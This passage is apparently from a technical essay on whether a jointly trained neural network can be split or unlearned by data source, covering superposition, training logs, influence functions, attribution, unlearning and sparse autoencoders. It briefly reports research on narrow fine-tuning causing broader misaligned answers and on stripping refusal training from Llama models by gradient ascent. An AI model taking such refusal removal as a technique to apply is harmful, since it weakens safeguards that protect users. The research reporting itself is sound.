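These networks are designed by hand, and there is no proof that training finds anything like them. The survey describes a small network with 50 neurons that was trained to apply a simple function to each of 100 features. When trained with the usual squared error, it computed the function for half of the features and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it spread the computation across neurons, using 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron. The choice of loss therefore partly determines how much computation features share.

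### Removing one of three overlapping features

For example, a two-dimensional layer might represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. Feature 1 comes only from source A, feature 2 only from source B, and feature 3 from both. Their directions are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and each pair has an inner product of −0.5.

Source A withdraws. A model trained without A would still have learned feature 3 from B, so only feature 1 should go. The engineer *projects out* direction 1, which means removing from every activation vector whatever part lies along w₁. Here that sets the first coordinate to zero. What remains of w₂ is (0, 0.87), and its inner product with the original w₂ is 0.75. The remainder of w₃ is (0, −0.87), and its inner product with w₂ is −0.75. With a third dimension, all three features could have been at right angles, and removing one would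 not have affected the others:

| | Two dimensions, before removal | Two dimensions, direction 1 removed | Three dimensions, direction 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of feature 2 when only feature 2 is active | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Interference between features 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Readout of feature 2 when 2 and 3 are both active | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The engineer could repair part of this damage. Multiplying the readouts by 4/3 brings feature 2 back to 1 when it is active alone, and a ReLU removes the negative interference. But when features 2 and 3 are both active, the original vector is w₂ + w₃ = (−1, 0), which lies entirely along direction 1. Removing that direction leaves zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. The network can no longer represent these two source B features together, although B withdrew nothing.

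Removing only the part of w₁ that no other feature uses would remove nothing in this example, because w₁ = −(w₂ + w₃). The same is usually true when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the other features' directions still span the whole space.

The reference model, trained from the start on B alone, does better than either engineer. It has only two features to represent in two dimensions, so it can place the features at right angles and read both perfectly. To match it, an engineer would have to delete feature 1 and also rearrange the remaining features.

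### The argument against a split

The example suggests an argument that nobody can cleanly split an ordinarily trained network by source:

1. The network represents more features than its layers have dimensions.
2. Features from different sources therefore overlap.
3. Removing a source means removing the directions of its features.
4. Removal therefore either harms the other sources or leaves a residue of the removed one.

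Real language models probably have more features than dimensions, but nobody has shown this by a direct count. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether superposition describes trained models. To settle it for one layer, someone would have to list more features than the layer has dimensions and show that a stated decoder can read each of them to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues found no published case of this for a trained network.

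The existing evidence is indirect. In small language models from the Pythia family, a sum of three neurons can pick out one compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't try to count features. Another study used a model of superposition to predict that a network's loss should fall as 1/m as its width m grows. In open language models, it measured an exponent of 0.91, compared with the predicted 1. The study tested for superposition only in the final step, where the network scores possible next tokens, and treated each token as a feature. There are certainly more tokens than dimensions at that step, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the vectors have a few thousand coordinates, but this is only weak evidence about the intermediate layers.

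Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which estimate feature directions from a network's activations, to extract as many as 34 million candidate directions from one language model. The researchers chose that number, and many of the directions may be duplicates or never active. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are even weaker evidence that features outnumber dimensions, because they can arise from random starting weights in a network with enough dimensions for every feature.

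Some evidence suggests that overlap between features affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a study of why fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave more widely. The study's explanation is that strengthening one feature also strengthens features with overlapping directions. When the researchers removed the half of the fine-tuning examples closest to toxic features, the number of misaligned answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 87 to 57. Removing as many examples at random helped less. But filtering with a language model as judge worked about as well as filtering by closeness to toxic features, so the result doesn't single out overlap as the cause.

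The bound on total overlap doesn't require features from different sources to overlap. Suppose the hospital and the newspaper each contribute 1,000 features to a layer of 1,000 dimensions. If all 2,000 directions share the whole space, their squared overlaps add up to at least 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 2,000. If each source has 500 dimensions to itself, features from different sources don't overlap. The minimum within each source is then 1,000 × 500 / 500 = 1,000, so the minimum total is again 2,000. By this measure, a layer divided by source can be packed as efficiently as a shared one.

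Dividing the dimensions by source has a drawback that the total doesn't show. Features of the same source are often active together, so overlaps within a source cause errors more often than overlaps between sources. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues avoided this drawback by mixing the two sets of features. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce overlap between sources, but geometry doesn't require it. A developer could change the training to reserve dimensions for a source, as methods discussed later do with parameters. This would require accepting more interference within each source, representing fewer features, or using a wider layer.

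The amount of data a source contributes also affects how much its features overlap with others. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined a feature's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring the sign. They trained small transformers with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial generators. Each generator produced four distinct sequences, each counted as a feature, so 12 features shared 4 dimensions. The best possible arrangement would have an entanglement of 0.43, but the average for well-represented features was around 0.8. The researchers then varied how much data one scarce generator supplied, training ten networks for each mixture. The scarce generator's features were more entangled than the others, and their entanglement fell towards the others' average as the generator's share of the data grew.

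Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect with five features in two dimensions. When they made one feature more frequent, the directions of the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it.

Li and colleagues then tried a more realistic case. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. To measure how clearly each model represented toxicity, they trained linear classifiers to tell toxic from harmless texts using the activations of the model's attention heads, the parallel units of an attention component. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the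 model with none, and they reached high accuracy on more heads. When the researchers shifted the activations away from the toxicity direction as the models wrote, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic text than the model trained without any.

These results fit the idea that a better-represented feature is easier to separate, but they are weaker evidence for it than the toy experiment. The researchers measured classifier accuracy in Olmo-1B, not overlap between directions, and a classifier can improve because the feature has become stronger. Toxic text also appears in many sources, although most of it came from a single forum here. If the pattern holds for sources, knowledge from small sources will be the hardest to remove cleanly. A village newspaper's features would be more entangled than a national newspaper's, and the company could reduce the entanglement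 only by training on more of the text it may later have to remove.

An engineer can remove a source without removing directions by subtracting the value of each of its features wherever that feature is active. In the example with three directions, suppose a text activates features 1 and 2, so that h = w₁ + w₂. If at most two features are ever active and strengths cannot be negative, only one combination of features can produce this vector. A sparse decoder can find that combination, and the engineer can then subtract w₁ and leave w₂ intact. On a text with features 2 and 3, the decoder finds that feature 1 is absent and the engineer subtracts nothing, so source B keeps everything it had.

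The method depends on an accurate decoder. A readout that uses a ReLU would estimate both features in h = w₁ + w₂ at 0.5 instead of 1. Subtracting half of w₁ would leave the other half as the residue that the argument predicts. The engineer also needs to know the features' directions, and cannot copy them from another network. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features from different random starting weights. The two networks distributed the features they shared differently over their neurons, and almost no neuron had a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other network. Sparse autoencoders recovered most of the represented feature values in these networks, where researchers could check the result against the known features.

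Subtraction also changes only the activations, not the weights that produce feature 1, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network without the subtraction. The company could use this method to switch the newspaper off in its own service, but not to delete it from a model that it publishes.

If the engineer deletes directions, the loss to the other sources depends on how many are removed. In a layer with m dimensions, removing r independent directions leaves an unrelated feature with an average readout of 1 − r/m. With 4,000 dimensions, deleting one direction lowers the average readout by a negligible 0.025%, deleting 400 lowers it by 10%, and deleting 2,000 lowers it by half. It may therefore be possible to make a model forget one fact with little damage, but a newspaper's archive, with all the people and events that only it covered, could easily account for thousands of directions.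 These figures assume that the directions are random with respect to each other. Deletion would do less harm if the sources were already nearly orthogonal.

As in the example, rescaling the readouts can repair some of the damage for features that are active alone, and interference does little harm between features that rarely occur together. Overlap with the newspaper's features might therefore do little harm to a network's performance on ordinary hospital texts. But it would do more harm on two kinds of input, which average performance can hide. First, an attacker can choose inputs that activate many overlapping features at once. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Second, some legitimate questions need features from different sources at the same time, such as the question about patients with the faulty pacemaker. These combinations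 are rare in training, so training does little to keep their features apart, yet the questions that need them are the ones that give a combined model its joint value.

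## Why a trained weight has no single source

Even if the hospital's features and the newspaper's features had directions that didn't overlap, the two sources would still mix in the weights. Both sources train the same weights, and each training step starts from where the earlier steps left them, so the newspaper's articles adjust weights that the hospital's records have already moved.

OpenMined attributes the mixing to addition, since no one can tell from a sum of 7 alone that the numbers added were 1 and 6. But someone who recorded the 1 can subtract it to recover the 6. If addition were the only obstacle, a developer could separate the sources by keeping a good enough log of the training.

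### Subtracting a logged update

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) logged which examples each batch contained and how much the batch changed every weight. A finished weight is exactly its starting value plus all the recorded changes, so they removed an example by subtracting the changes made by the batches that contained it.

A full log of weight changes is large because each entry has as many numbers as the model has weights. For a billion two-byte weights, 100,000 entries would take up 200 terabytes. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a much smaller log, with 32 bytes for each small batch. Each entry contains the random seed, the learning rate and the step number, and a separate file lists the order of the samples. If the company also keeps the data and the starting weights, it can run the training again and recompute every change.

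Yet subtracting a correctly logged change can give the wrong answer, as a model with a single weight w shows. The loss on an example is (w − t)²/2, where t is the value of w that fits the example perfectly, so the gradient is w − t. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves the weight halfway to t. Source A has one example with t = 1, and source B has one with t = 3. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on A and then on B:

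| | Weight before | Gradient | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step on A | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step on B, after A | 0.5 | −2.5 | +1.25 | 1.75 |
| Step on B, without A | 0 | −3 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

Source A then withdraws. Subtracting its logged change of 0.5 from 1.75 leaves 1.25, but a model trained on B alone would have a weight of 1.5. They differ because A had already moved the weight towards 3, which made B's gradient smaller and reduced B's change by 0.25. That reduction is recorded in B's log entry, so subtracting A's entry doesn't remove it. Graves and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. They found that subtraction does little harm when it affects few batches, as with one person's record, but a newspaper's archive could be in most batches.

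If the gradients were constant, subtracting A's contribution would leave the weight that B alone would produce. Suppose A's gradient is −1 and B's is −3 whatever the weight is. Training on A then moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, and training on B moves it to 2. Subtracting A's 0.5 leaves 1.5, which is what B alone would give. The obstacle to splitting the weight by source is therefore that each change depends on the changes before it, not that the changes are added together.

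OpenMined proposes concatenation as the alternative to addition, but for the same reason, concatenation is not enough. The log is already a concatenation, since it keeps +0.5 and +1.25 as separate entries, but B's entry still depends on A. Subtraction works only if B's entry was computed without A, as in sharded training, where separate models learn from separate portions of the data.

A formula for the final weight shows what the sources contribute together. Let a be 1 if the model trains on A and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for B:

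w = 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.25ab

The last term appears only when both sources are present, so it belongs to neither of them alone. Its value also depends on the order of training. If B comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 1.5 and then down to 1.25, and A's logged change is −0.25 instead of +0.5. Subtracting that change gives 1.5, the correct weight for training on B alone, because no later step depended on A.

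### From two steps to many

With more steps, the log becomes a less accurate measure of how much a source still affects the weight. If the model takes one step on A and then ten on B, each step on B halves both the weight's distance to 3 and the difference A made. After the ten steps on B, A's effect on the weight is about 0.0005. The log still lists A's change as 0.5, so subtracting it would overcorrect by a factor of about a thousand.

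Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, derived an approximate formula for networks with many weights:

final weights ≈ starting weights − η × (sum of all gradients at the starting weights) + corrections

The sum of gradients is the same in any order, so an engineer can remove an example's share by adding its gradients back. The corrections depend on order and involve the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how fast each weight's gradient changes as any weight changes. In the one-weight example, the Hessian is the single number 1, the sum of gradients contributes 2, and the correction is −0.25.

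Thudi, Deza and colleagues estimate that the main correction grows with the number of steps, the curvature of the loss and the distance the weights have moved. It vanishes if the loss is linear, meaning its gradients are constant. In image classifiers trained for 7,812 steps, their estimate grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The formula is less reliable for a large language model, whose weights move far from their starting values over many more steps. Nonlinear training can also amplify an early difference instead of halving it, so we can't tell how much of a logged change remains from its size or age.

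Experiments with language models confirm that order matters. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in sequence. They varied only the position of one dataset, which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Removing that dataset leaves the same training sequence in every case, so all four versions have the same reference model.

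The researchers then tried to remove the refusal training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on its examples. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when that training had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. For linear models, Yu and colleagues proved that versions trained in different orders move apart exponentially under this procedure, so they cannot all match the reference. The proof applies to methods that use gradients from only the withdrawn data. A company that also uses the retained data or a training log may do better.

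### Estimating a source's effect after training

Research on *training data attribution* asks how a model's output would have changed if some of the training data had been missing. One widely studied method, the *influence function*, estimates this without retraining. Let θ be the trained weights, ∇ℓⱼ the gradient of the loss on example j, and H the Hessian of the total loss over all examples. The weights without example j are approximately

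θ₋ⱼ ≈ θ + H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ(θ)

At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Deleting example j makes the sum nonzero, and the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this sum into the change in the weights needed to return it to zero. The inner product of that change with the gradient of a particular output estimates the deletion's effect on that output.

In the one-weight example, training on both sources until the loss stops falling gives w = 2. At that weight, A's gradient is 1 and the Hessian is 2, so the formula predicts a weight of 2.5 without A, but the correct value is 3. The error arises because the formula uses the Hessian from before the removal, and removing half of the data halves it. If B had 999 examples and A only one, the prediction would be 2.999998, and the correct value would still be 3. Influence functions are therefore better suited to single examples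 than to sources that supply a large share of the data.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, that H has an inverse, and that retraining would lead to a nearby minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom explain in *MAGIC* (2025) that the estimates are nearly perfect when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), but the simple formula does not hold for deep networks. The Hessian is also too large to compute in full, since a billion weights give it 10¹⁸ entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to approximate it. Bae and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Influence functions*, found that the estimates often match retraining poorly in neural networks. The estimates are closer to the effect of removing an example while trying to keep the model's predictions unchanged.

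A high influence score may not show where a fact came from. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training text can score highly because it resembles the question in some way unrelated to the fact. For example, a newspaper article might score highly on a question about a patient's pacemaker because both contain dates in the same format.

Another family of methods uses information from throughout training, not only the final model. TracIn, published in 2020, estimates how much training on an example reduced the model's loss on a test question. For each of several copies of the model saved during training, it multiplies the learning rate by the inner product of two gradients, one from the training example and one from the test question. It then adds up the results.

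Such an estimate can miss the effect of later training steps. In the one-weight example, with a test question whose correct value is 3, the gradients at A's step are −1 for A and −3 for the question. TracIn would estimate that A reduces the loss by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But the final loss is 0.78 with A and 1.125 without it, a lasting reduction of only 0.34, because B's step would have made up most of the difference without A.

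Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, includes these later effects by differentiating backwards through the whole training run. It starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights. It then moves back one step at a time, calculating how a small change in the weights at that point would have affected the output, and how much each example contributed at that step. In the example, A's step moved the weight by 0.5, and B's step halves any earlier difference. Multiplying these gives 0.25, exactly the effect of removing A. MAGIC can do this because it fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it describes one training run instead of an average over many.

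A third approach is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and compare the results. This measures real retraining, including the effects of one source on another, but each subset requires a new training run. For two sources, four runs cover every case, and they show that the question "How much of the weight came from A?" has several answers:

| Measure | Source A | Source B | Total |
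|---|---|---|---|
| Logged change, A first | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Effect of adding the source to an untrained model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Effect of removing the source from the full model | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Average of the adding and removing effects | 0.375 | 1.375 | 1.75 |

The averages add up to the actual weight of 1.75 because each includes half of the joint term of −0.25. With more sources, a source's average contribution over every order of adding them is called its Shapley value. It might be a reasonable basis for dividing a payment between data owners, but subtracting A's average of 0.375 from the weight leaves 1.375, while removing A should leave 1.5.

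### Does attribution require tracing every path?

OpenMined's figure of (w · n)ᵗ paths corresponds to choosing one of w weights and one of n examples at each of t steps. Just 2 weights, 3 examples and 4 steps give 6⁴ = 1,296 paths, and a real model has too many for anyone to list.

A program can calculate attribution without listing every path. All the paths that reach the same weight at the same step continue identically from there, so the program can add up their effects and carry forward a single number. With two weights it needs two running totals, however many paths there are. Ordinary training already uses this method to calculate gradients through a network's layers, where the number of paths also grows exponentially with depth.

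MAGIC applies the same idea to training steps. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, a run of T steps requires computation equivalent to about T + T log T training steps, which in practice is three to five times as much as training the model. The computation does not grow exponentially. To find the effect of one source, the company could instead retrain without it, which takes no more computation than the original training. Attribution can therefore be feasible, even though OpenMined is right that brute-force tracing is hopeless.

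MAGIC needs a separate pass through the training for each output it explains, so explaining many outputs takes a lot of computation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one pass can measure a weighted combination of outputs. They use a small number of well-chosen combinations to estimate the influence of every example on every output, and they tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

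OpenMined also argues that influence functions struggle because addition has destroyed the information they are meant to recover. This is a fair argument when only the finished weights are available, since the forging experiments showed that different datasets can produce the same weights. But a developer who has kept the data, its order and the starting weights still has the information.

### How accurate the estimates are

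Researchers usually judge attribution methods by the *linear datamodeling score*. They remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each subset, and compare the actual changes in an output with the predicted ones. The score is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly and 0 means it did no better than chance. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, the test assumes that the effect of a subset is the sum of its examples' effects.

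Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on three collections of instructions with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's predictions of the model's loss on multiple-choice exam questions scored 0.97, while two earlier methods did no better than chance.

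Across the experiments, the scores fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%. A source such as the hospital may supply more than 1% of the examples, and its examples are not a random selection. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, so it couldn't attribute anything Gemma had learned before that.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models trained from scratch. The models had 86 million or 152 million parameters and learned from web text mixed with four families of synthetic arithmetic examples. When the researchers differentiated back through all 30,518 steps of the smaller model's training, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth per step multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³ over the full run, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the scores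 finite, but they were barely related to the results of retraining, with datamodeling scores of 0.217 and 0.168 in two runs.

The method worked much better over short stretches of training. In four 100-step windows, the larger model's datamodeling scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. But the rankings of individual blocks of text were almost unrelated between runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Patterns for whole families of data did recur, which is more encouraging for attribution by source.

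The same study also shows that adding up scores for individual examples can mislead. The family of worked arithmetic solutions had an average score near zero, because many blocks scored as strongly helpful and many others as strongly harmful. But when Lee and colleagues removed the whole family and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The two measurements covered different lengths of training, and the worked solutions had the same format as the test, so part of what the model lost may have been the format. Even so, the average score alone would have made the family seem unimportant.

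### An estimate is not a removable part

Perfect attribution would let the company calculate how much the newspaper's archive improved the answer to a doctor's question. The company could then pay the newspaper accordingly, or withhold answers that depended heavily on the archive. But it still wouldn't have a version of the model without the archive's influence, because a score for one answer doesn't specify how to change the weights.

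The influence-function formula estimates a change to the weights, and some machine unlearning methods apply similar changes to a finished model. But a change that correctly removes a source from one combination of sources may be wrong for another. In the one-weight example, removing A should lower the weight by 0.25 if B stays and by 0.5 if B has been removed. With 20 sources, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 selections of the other 19, and the correct change for A could differ for each. A single stored part for A can be right for all of them only if the sources' effects on the weights add together.

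## Splitting a network after ordinary training

A company that has trained one model on pooled data may still want to split it by source, because retraining a large model each time a source withdraws its data costs too much. The company could look for the weights that hold a source's knowledge, train the model to forget the source, sort the features in the model's activations, or break its weights into smaller components.

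None of these methods can meet the condition of independent training, because all the sources have already influenced the weights. Joint value needs no extra work, since a model trained on pooled data can draw on all its sources at once. That leaves removal and selective use. Removal can only be verified by testing, because the remaining weights were trained with the withdrawn source included.

### Finding the weights that hold the knowledge

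The company can't simply delete the neurons that hold knowledge from the newspaper, because most neurons also hold other knowledge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the same is true of attention heads.

Researchers measure which parts of a network matter for a given body of knowledge. In *circuit discovery*, they run the network on texts that need the knowledge, replace the signal on one connection with the signal from a different text, and record how much the output changes. The connections with the largest effects form a circuit. An engineer can then freeze the rest of the network and train only the circuit's components, to change or remove the knowledge.

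Doubts about this procedure go back at least to 2023, when Peter Hase and colleagues published *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They found that where such measurements located a fact was a poor guide to where editing the weights would change it.

One reason may be that circuits move during further training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and extracted circuits at regular intervals. The attention parts of the circuits shifted a great deal, even on a task the model had already mastered, while the feedforward parts shifted less. The researchers then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on arithmetic while preserving its performance on science questions. They trained all the parameters, only the 800 components picked out by circuit discovery, or 800 components chosen at random. Both restricted versions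 did better than training everything, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that freezing everything outside the current circuit also freezes components that the skill would have moved into. When they enlarged the circuit, choosing components by circuit discovery did beat choosing them at random.

Localisation looked slightly better when the target was factual knowledge. The same researchers trained a model to forget hazardous biology and measured its accuracy on biology questions, which should fall, and on general science questions, which should not:

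| Components trained | Biology questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| 800 at random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| 800 in the circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% |

The circuit beat the random choice by two percentage points on forgetting and by 1.6 points on retention. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the feedforward blocks, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge and change less in fine-tuning. A newspaper's exclusive reports are factual knowledge, so this is the more relevant case for splitting a network by source, but the gain is small.

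Using gradients to locate knowledge takes less computation. The method SalUn changes only the weights with the largest gradients on the data to be forgotten. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether this selection matters. They trained an 18-layer image classifier, then made it forget one class of image, such as cats, by changing the selected half of the weights, a random half, or all of them. The classifier stopped predicting the class in all three cases, and the three versions retained nearly the same amount of information about the class internally. In a smaller check on three classes, selecting 10% to 70% of the weights by gradient also had no consistent advantage over selecting them at random.

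The gradients explain much of this result. Before any selection, the later layers held about 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class and about 95% for the classes to be kept. A large gradient therefore shows where the finished network is sensitive to change in general, which may not be where it stores its knowledge about cats. When Habbati and colleagues froze the last block of layers and trained only the earlier ones, the classifier could still learn to stop predicting the class.

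They also argue that the selections aren't specific to a class, because the selections for two classes overlap as much as a selection for one class overlaps with a selection for all the retained data. Their overlap score of 0.397 means that two selections, each covering half the weights, share about 57% of their weights, while two random halves would share 50%. Such a low overlap doesn't rule out selections that are specific to each class. The random half's equal performance is better evidence that the selection contributes little.

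An engineer can at most use circuits and gradients to find where to apply a removal method. They would allow selective use only if the sources depended on largely separate components, so that the company could switch off one source's components without harming the others. Neither experiment found this separation.

### Training a model to forget

*Machine unlearning* usually means further training with a new objective. Habbati and colleagues used a common one for classifiers:

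loss = (average loss on the withdrawn data, with wrong labels) + λ × (average loss on the retained data, with correct labels)

The procedure gives each withdrawn image a random incorrect label, so the first term pushes the network away from the right answer. The second term protects the other classes, and λ sets the balance between them. For language models, engineers often raise the loss on the withdrawn text instead.

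This objective doesn't contain the reference model, and minimizing it can produce a different model. For example, if the newspaper withdraws, the reference model would still get the election result right, because a web page also reported it. The first term trains the model being trained to get that result wrong, while the second trains it to get the web page right. Whether it ends up getting the result right depends on λ and on how long the training lasts.

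To measure how close the result is to the reference, researchers first compare outputs. They check the accuracy on withdrawn and retained data, and whether the model's responses reveal that particular records were in its training set. They can also compare the representations inside the two networks. Habbati and colleagues measured how often the forgotten class could still be recognised from the network's internal features. They used two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred:

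| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| After forgetting, selected weights changed | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| After forgetting, random weights changed | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| After forgetting, all weights changed | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks that had "forgotten" a class never predicted it, but the class could be identified from their features more than twice as often as from those of the retrained reference network. Images of the class still formed a compact cluster in the features, about as distinct as before, whereas in the retrained network they did not. The procedure had suppressed the class in the output but left most of the knowledge about it in the network.

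The reference figure is 41.5% rather than zero because a network that has never seen a cat still represents fur, ears and eyes, so its features partly single out cats. As with recited text, even a perfect removal would not score zero. On CIFAR-100, the forgetting procedures scored about the same as retraining, but an untrained network scored nearly the same too. The researchers caution that the test has too little room there to show a difference, so the result isn't evidence that unlearning worked.

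These results cover only small image classifiers and one type of objective, and a class of images is more like a topic than a source. Habbati and colleagues cite several earlier studies that also found that models still held substantial information they had apparently forgotten. They suggest that effective methods will have to change the representations directly. The biology experiment with Mistral doesn't show whether language models lose the knowledge or only suppress it, because accuracy on exam questions could fall in either case.

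Suppression might be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but not for one that publishes them.

Unlearning also doesn't let one model use a source for some users and not for others. Each run produces another fixed model, so a hospital that wants only its own doctors to use its records needs two complete models. With more sources, the company would have to prepare a model for every selection it wanted to offer, or remove sources one after another, which may let errors build up. In the refusal training experiments described earlier, the same unlearning procedure also had very different effects depending on when the model had learned the material.

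### Sorting features by source

An engineer who knew the network's features could try assigning each one to a source. *Sparse autoencoders* estimate features without anyone naming them in advance. Researchers run the network on a large amount of unlabelled text, save the activation vectors h of one layer, and train a small second network to rebuild each vector from a few directions:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

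ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of the matrix D are the candidate feature directions. Each entry of z, called a *latent*, measures the strength of one direction in the current text. In the original design, training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on the sum of the latents that keeps most of them at zero. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, researchers typically train an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens of text.

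The autoencoder receives only activation vectors, so its latents don't indicate which data source a feature came from. The company can count how often each latent is active on the newspaper's text, but this only shows how often the network uses the feature there, not whether it learned the feature there. A latent for product recalls might be more active on the newspaper than on any other source, even though the network would have learned the same feature from the web pages alone. A model that had never trained on hospital records would still have many latents that are active on them.

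Latents can be useful when a person knows what to remove. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues described in the survey, a classifier predicted people's professions from a language model's activations. Gender predicted profession perfectly in its training examples, so the classifier relied on gender. The researchers identified 67 latents in the small model Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier, and a human annotator switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised this accuracy from 18.2% to only 50.0%, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 92.9%.

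A human reader can recognise a latent for gender from the texts that activate it, but such texts would give an annotator no clue to whether a latent for elections came from the newspaper or the web. Editing can also do damage even when the right latents are found. Cassano and colleagues applied published methods of this kind to image generators and found visible flaws in 43% to 61% of the pictures, compared with 1% or 2% without the edit. Weaker edits left some of the unwanted concept behind.

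Sorting latents by source also requires stable units, but the number and meaning of the latents depend partly on the autoencoder. In *feature splitting*, for example, a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen without any finer structure in the data. They generated points from two clusters, so there were only two features to find. Over a wide range of penalties, an autoencoder with 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best autoencoder with two.

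Another problem, *absorption*, would directly affect a removal. Suppose feature 1 is "product recall" and feature 2 is "pacemaker recall", so feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is. Let their directions w₁ and w₂ be at right angles, with no superposition at all. Shi and colleagues give an example, due to Chanin and colleagues, in which the autoencoder can choose between two solutions:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
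|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | w₁ | w₁ |
| Direction of latent 2 | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |
| Active latents on a toaster recall | Latent 1 | Latent 1 |
| Active latents on a pacemaker recall | Latents 1 and 2 | Latent 2 |
| Penalty on a pacemaker recall | 2 | 1 |

Both solutions rebuild every activation vector perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower penalty. If the company then assigns latent 2 to the newspaper and deletes it, the model loses the general idea of a recall on every text about pacemakers, although it also learned that idea from the web. Chanin and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with "s" did not activate on the word "short", and a latent for that word activated instead. They estimated absorption rates of up to about 35% for some autoencoders, though these rates depend on thresholds they set by hand.

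Autoencoders also differ between training runs. Leask and colleagues trained two on the same activations from different random starting points. For 94% of the latents in the first, the second had one with a similar direction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that recur carry most of the useful signal. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns, although as a group they occupy a reproducible subspace. An engineer might therefore do better to assign each source a subspace instead of individual latents. But much of what only one source contributes is rare, and autoencoders recover rare features least well in synthetic tests.

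The latents don't capture all of the activation. The largest autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, captured at least 65% of the variance in one layer, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. If part of the newspaper's contribution is in this remainder, deleting all of the newspaper's latents won't remove it.

Of the post-training methods discussed so far, autoencoders suit selective use most naturally, because an operator can switch latents off for one request and on again for the next. Like the feature subtraction described earlier, switching latents off does not delete the underlying knowledge.

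### Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* divides the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), then at the research organisation Apollo Research, introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Any vector can be written as a sum in endless ways, so they set three criteria:

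- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** The network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
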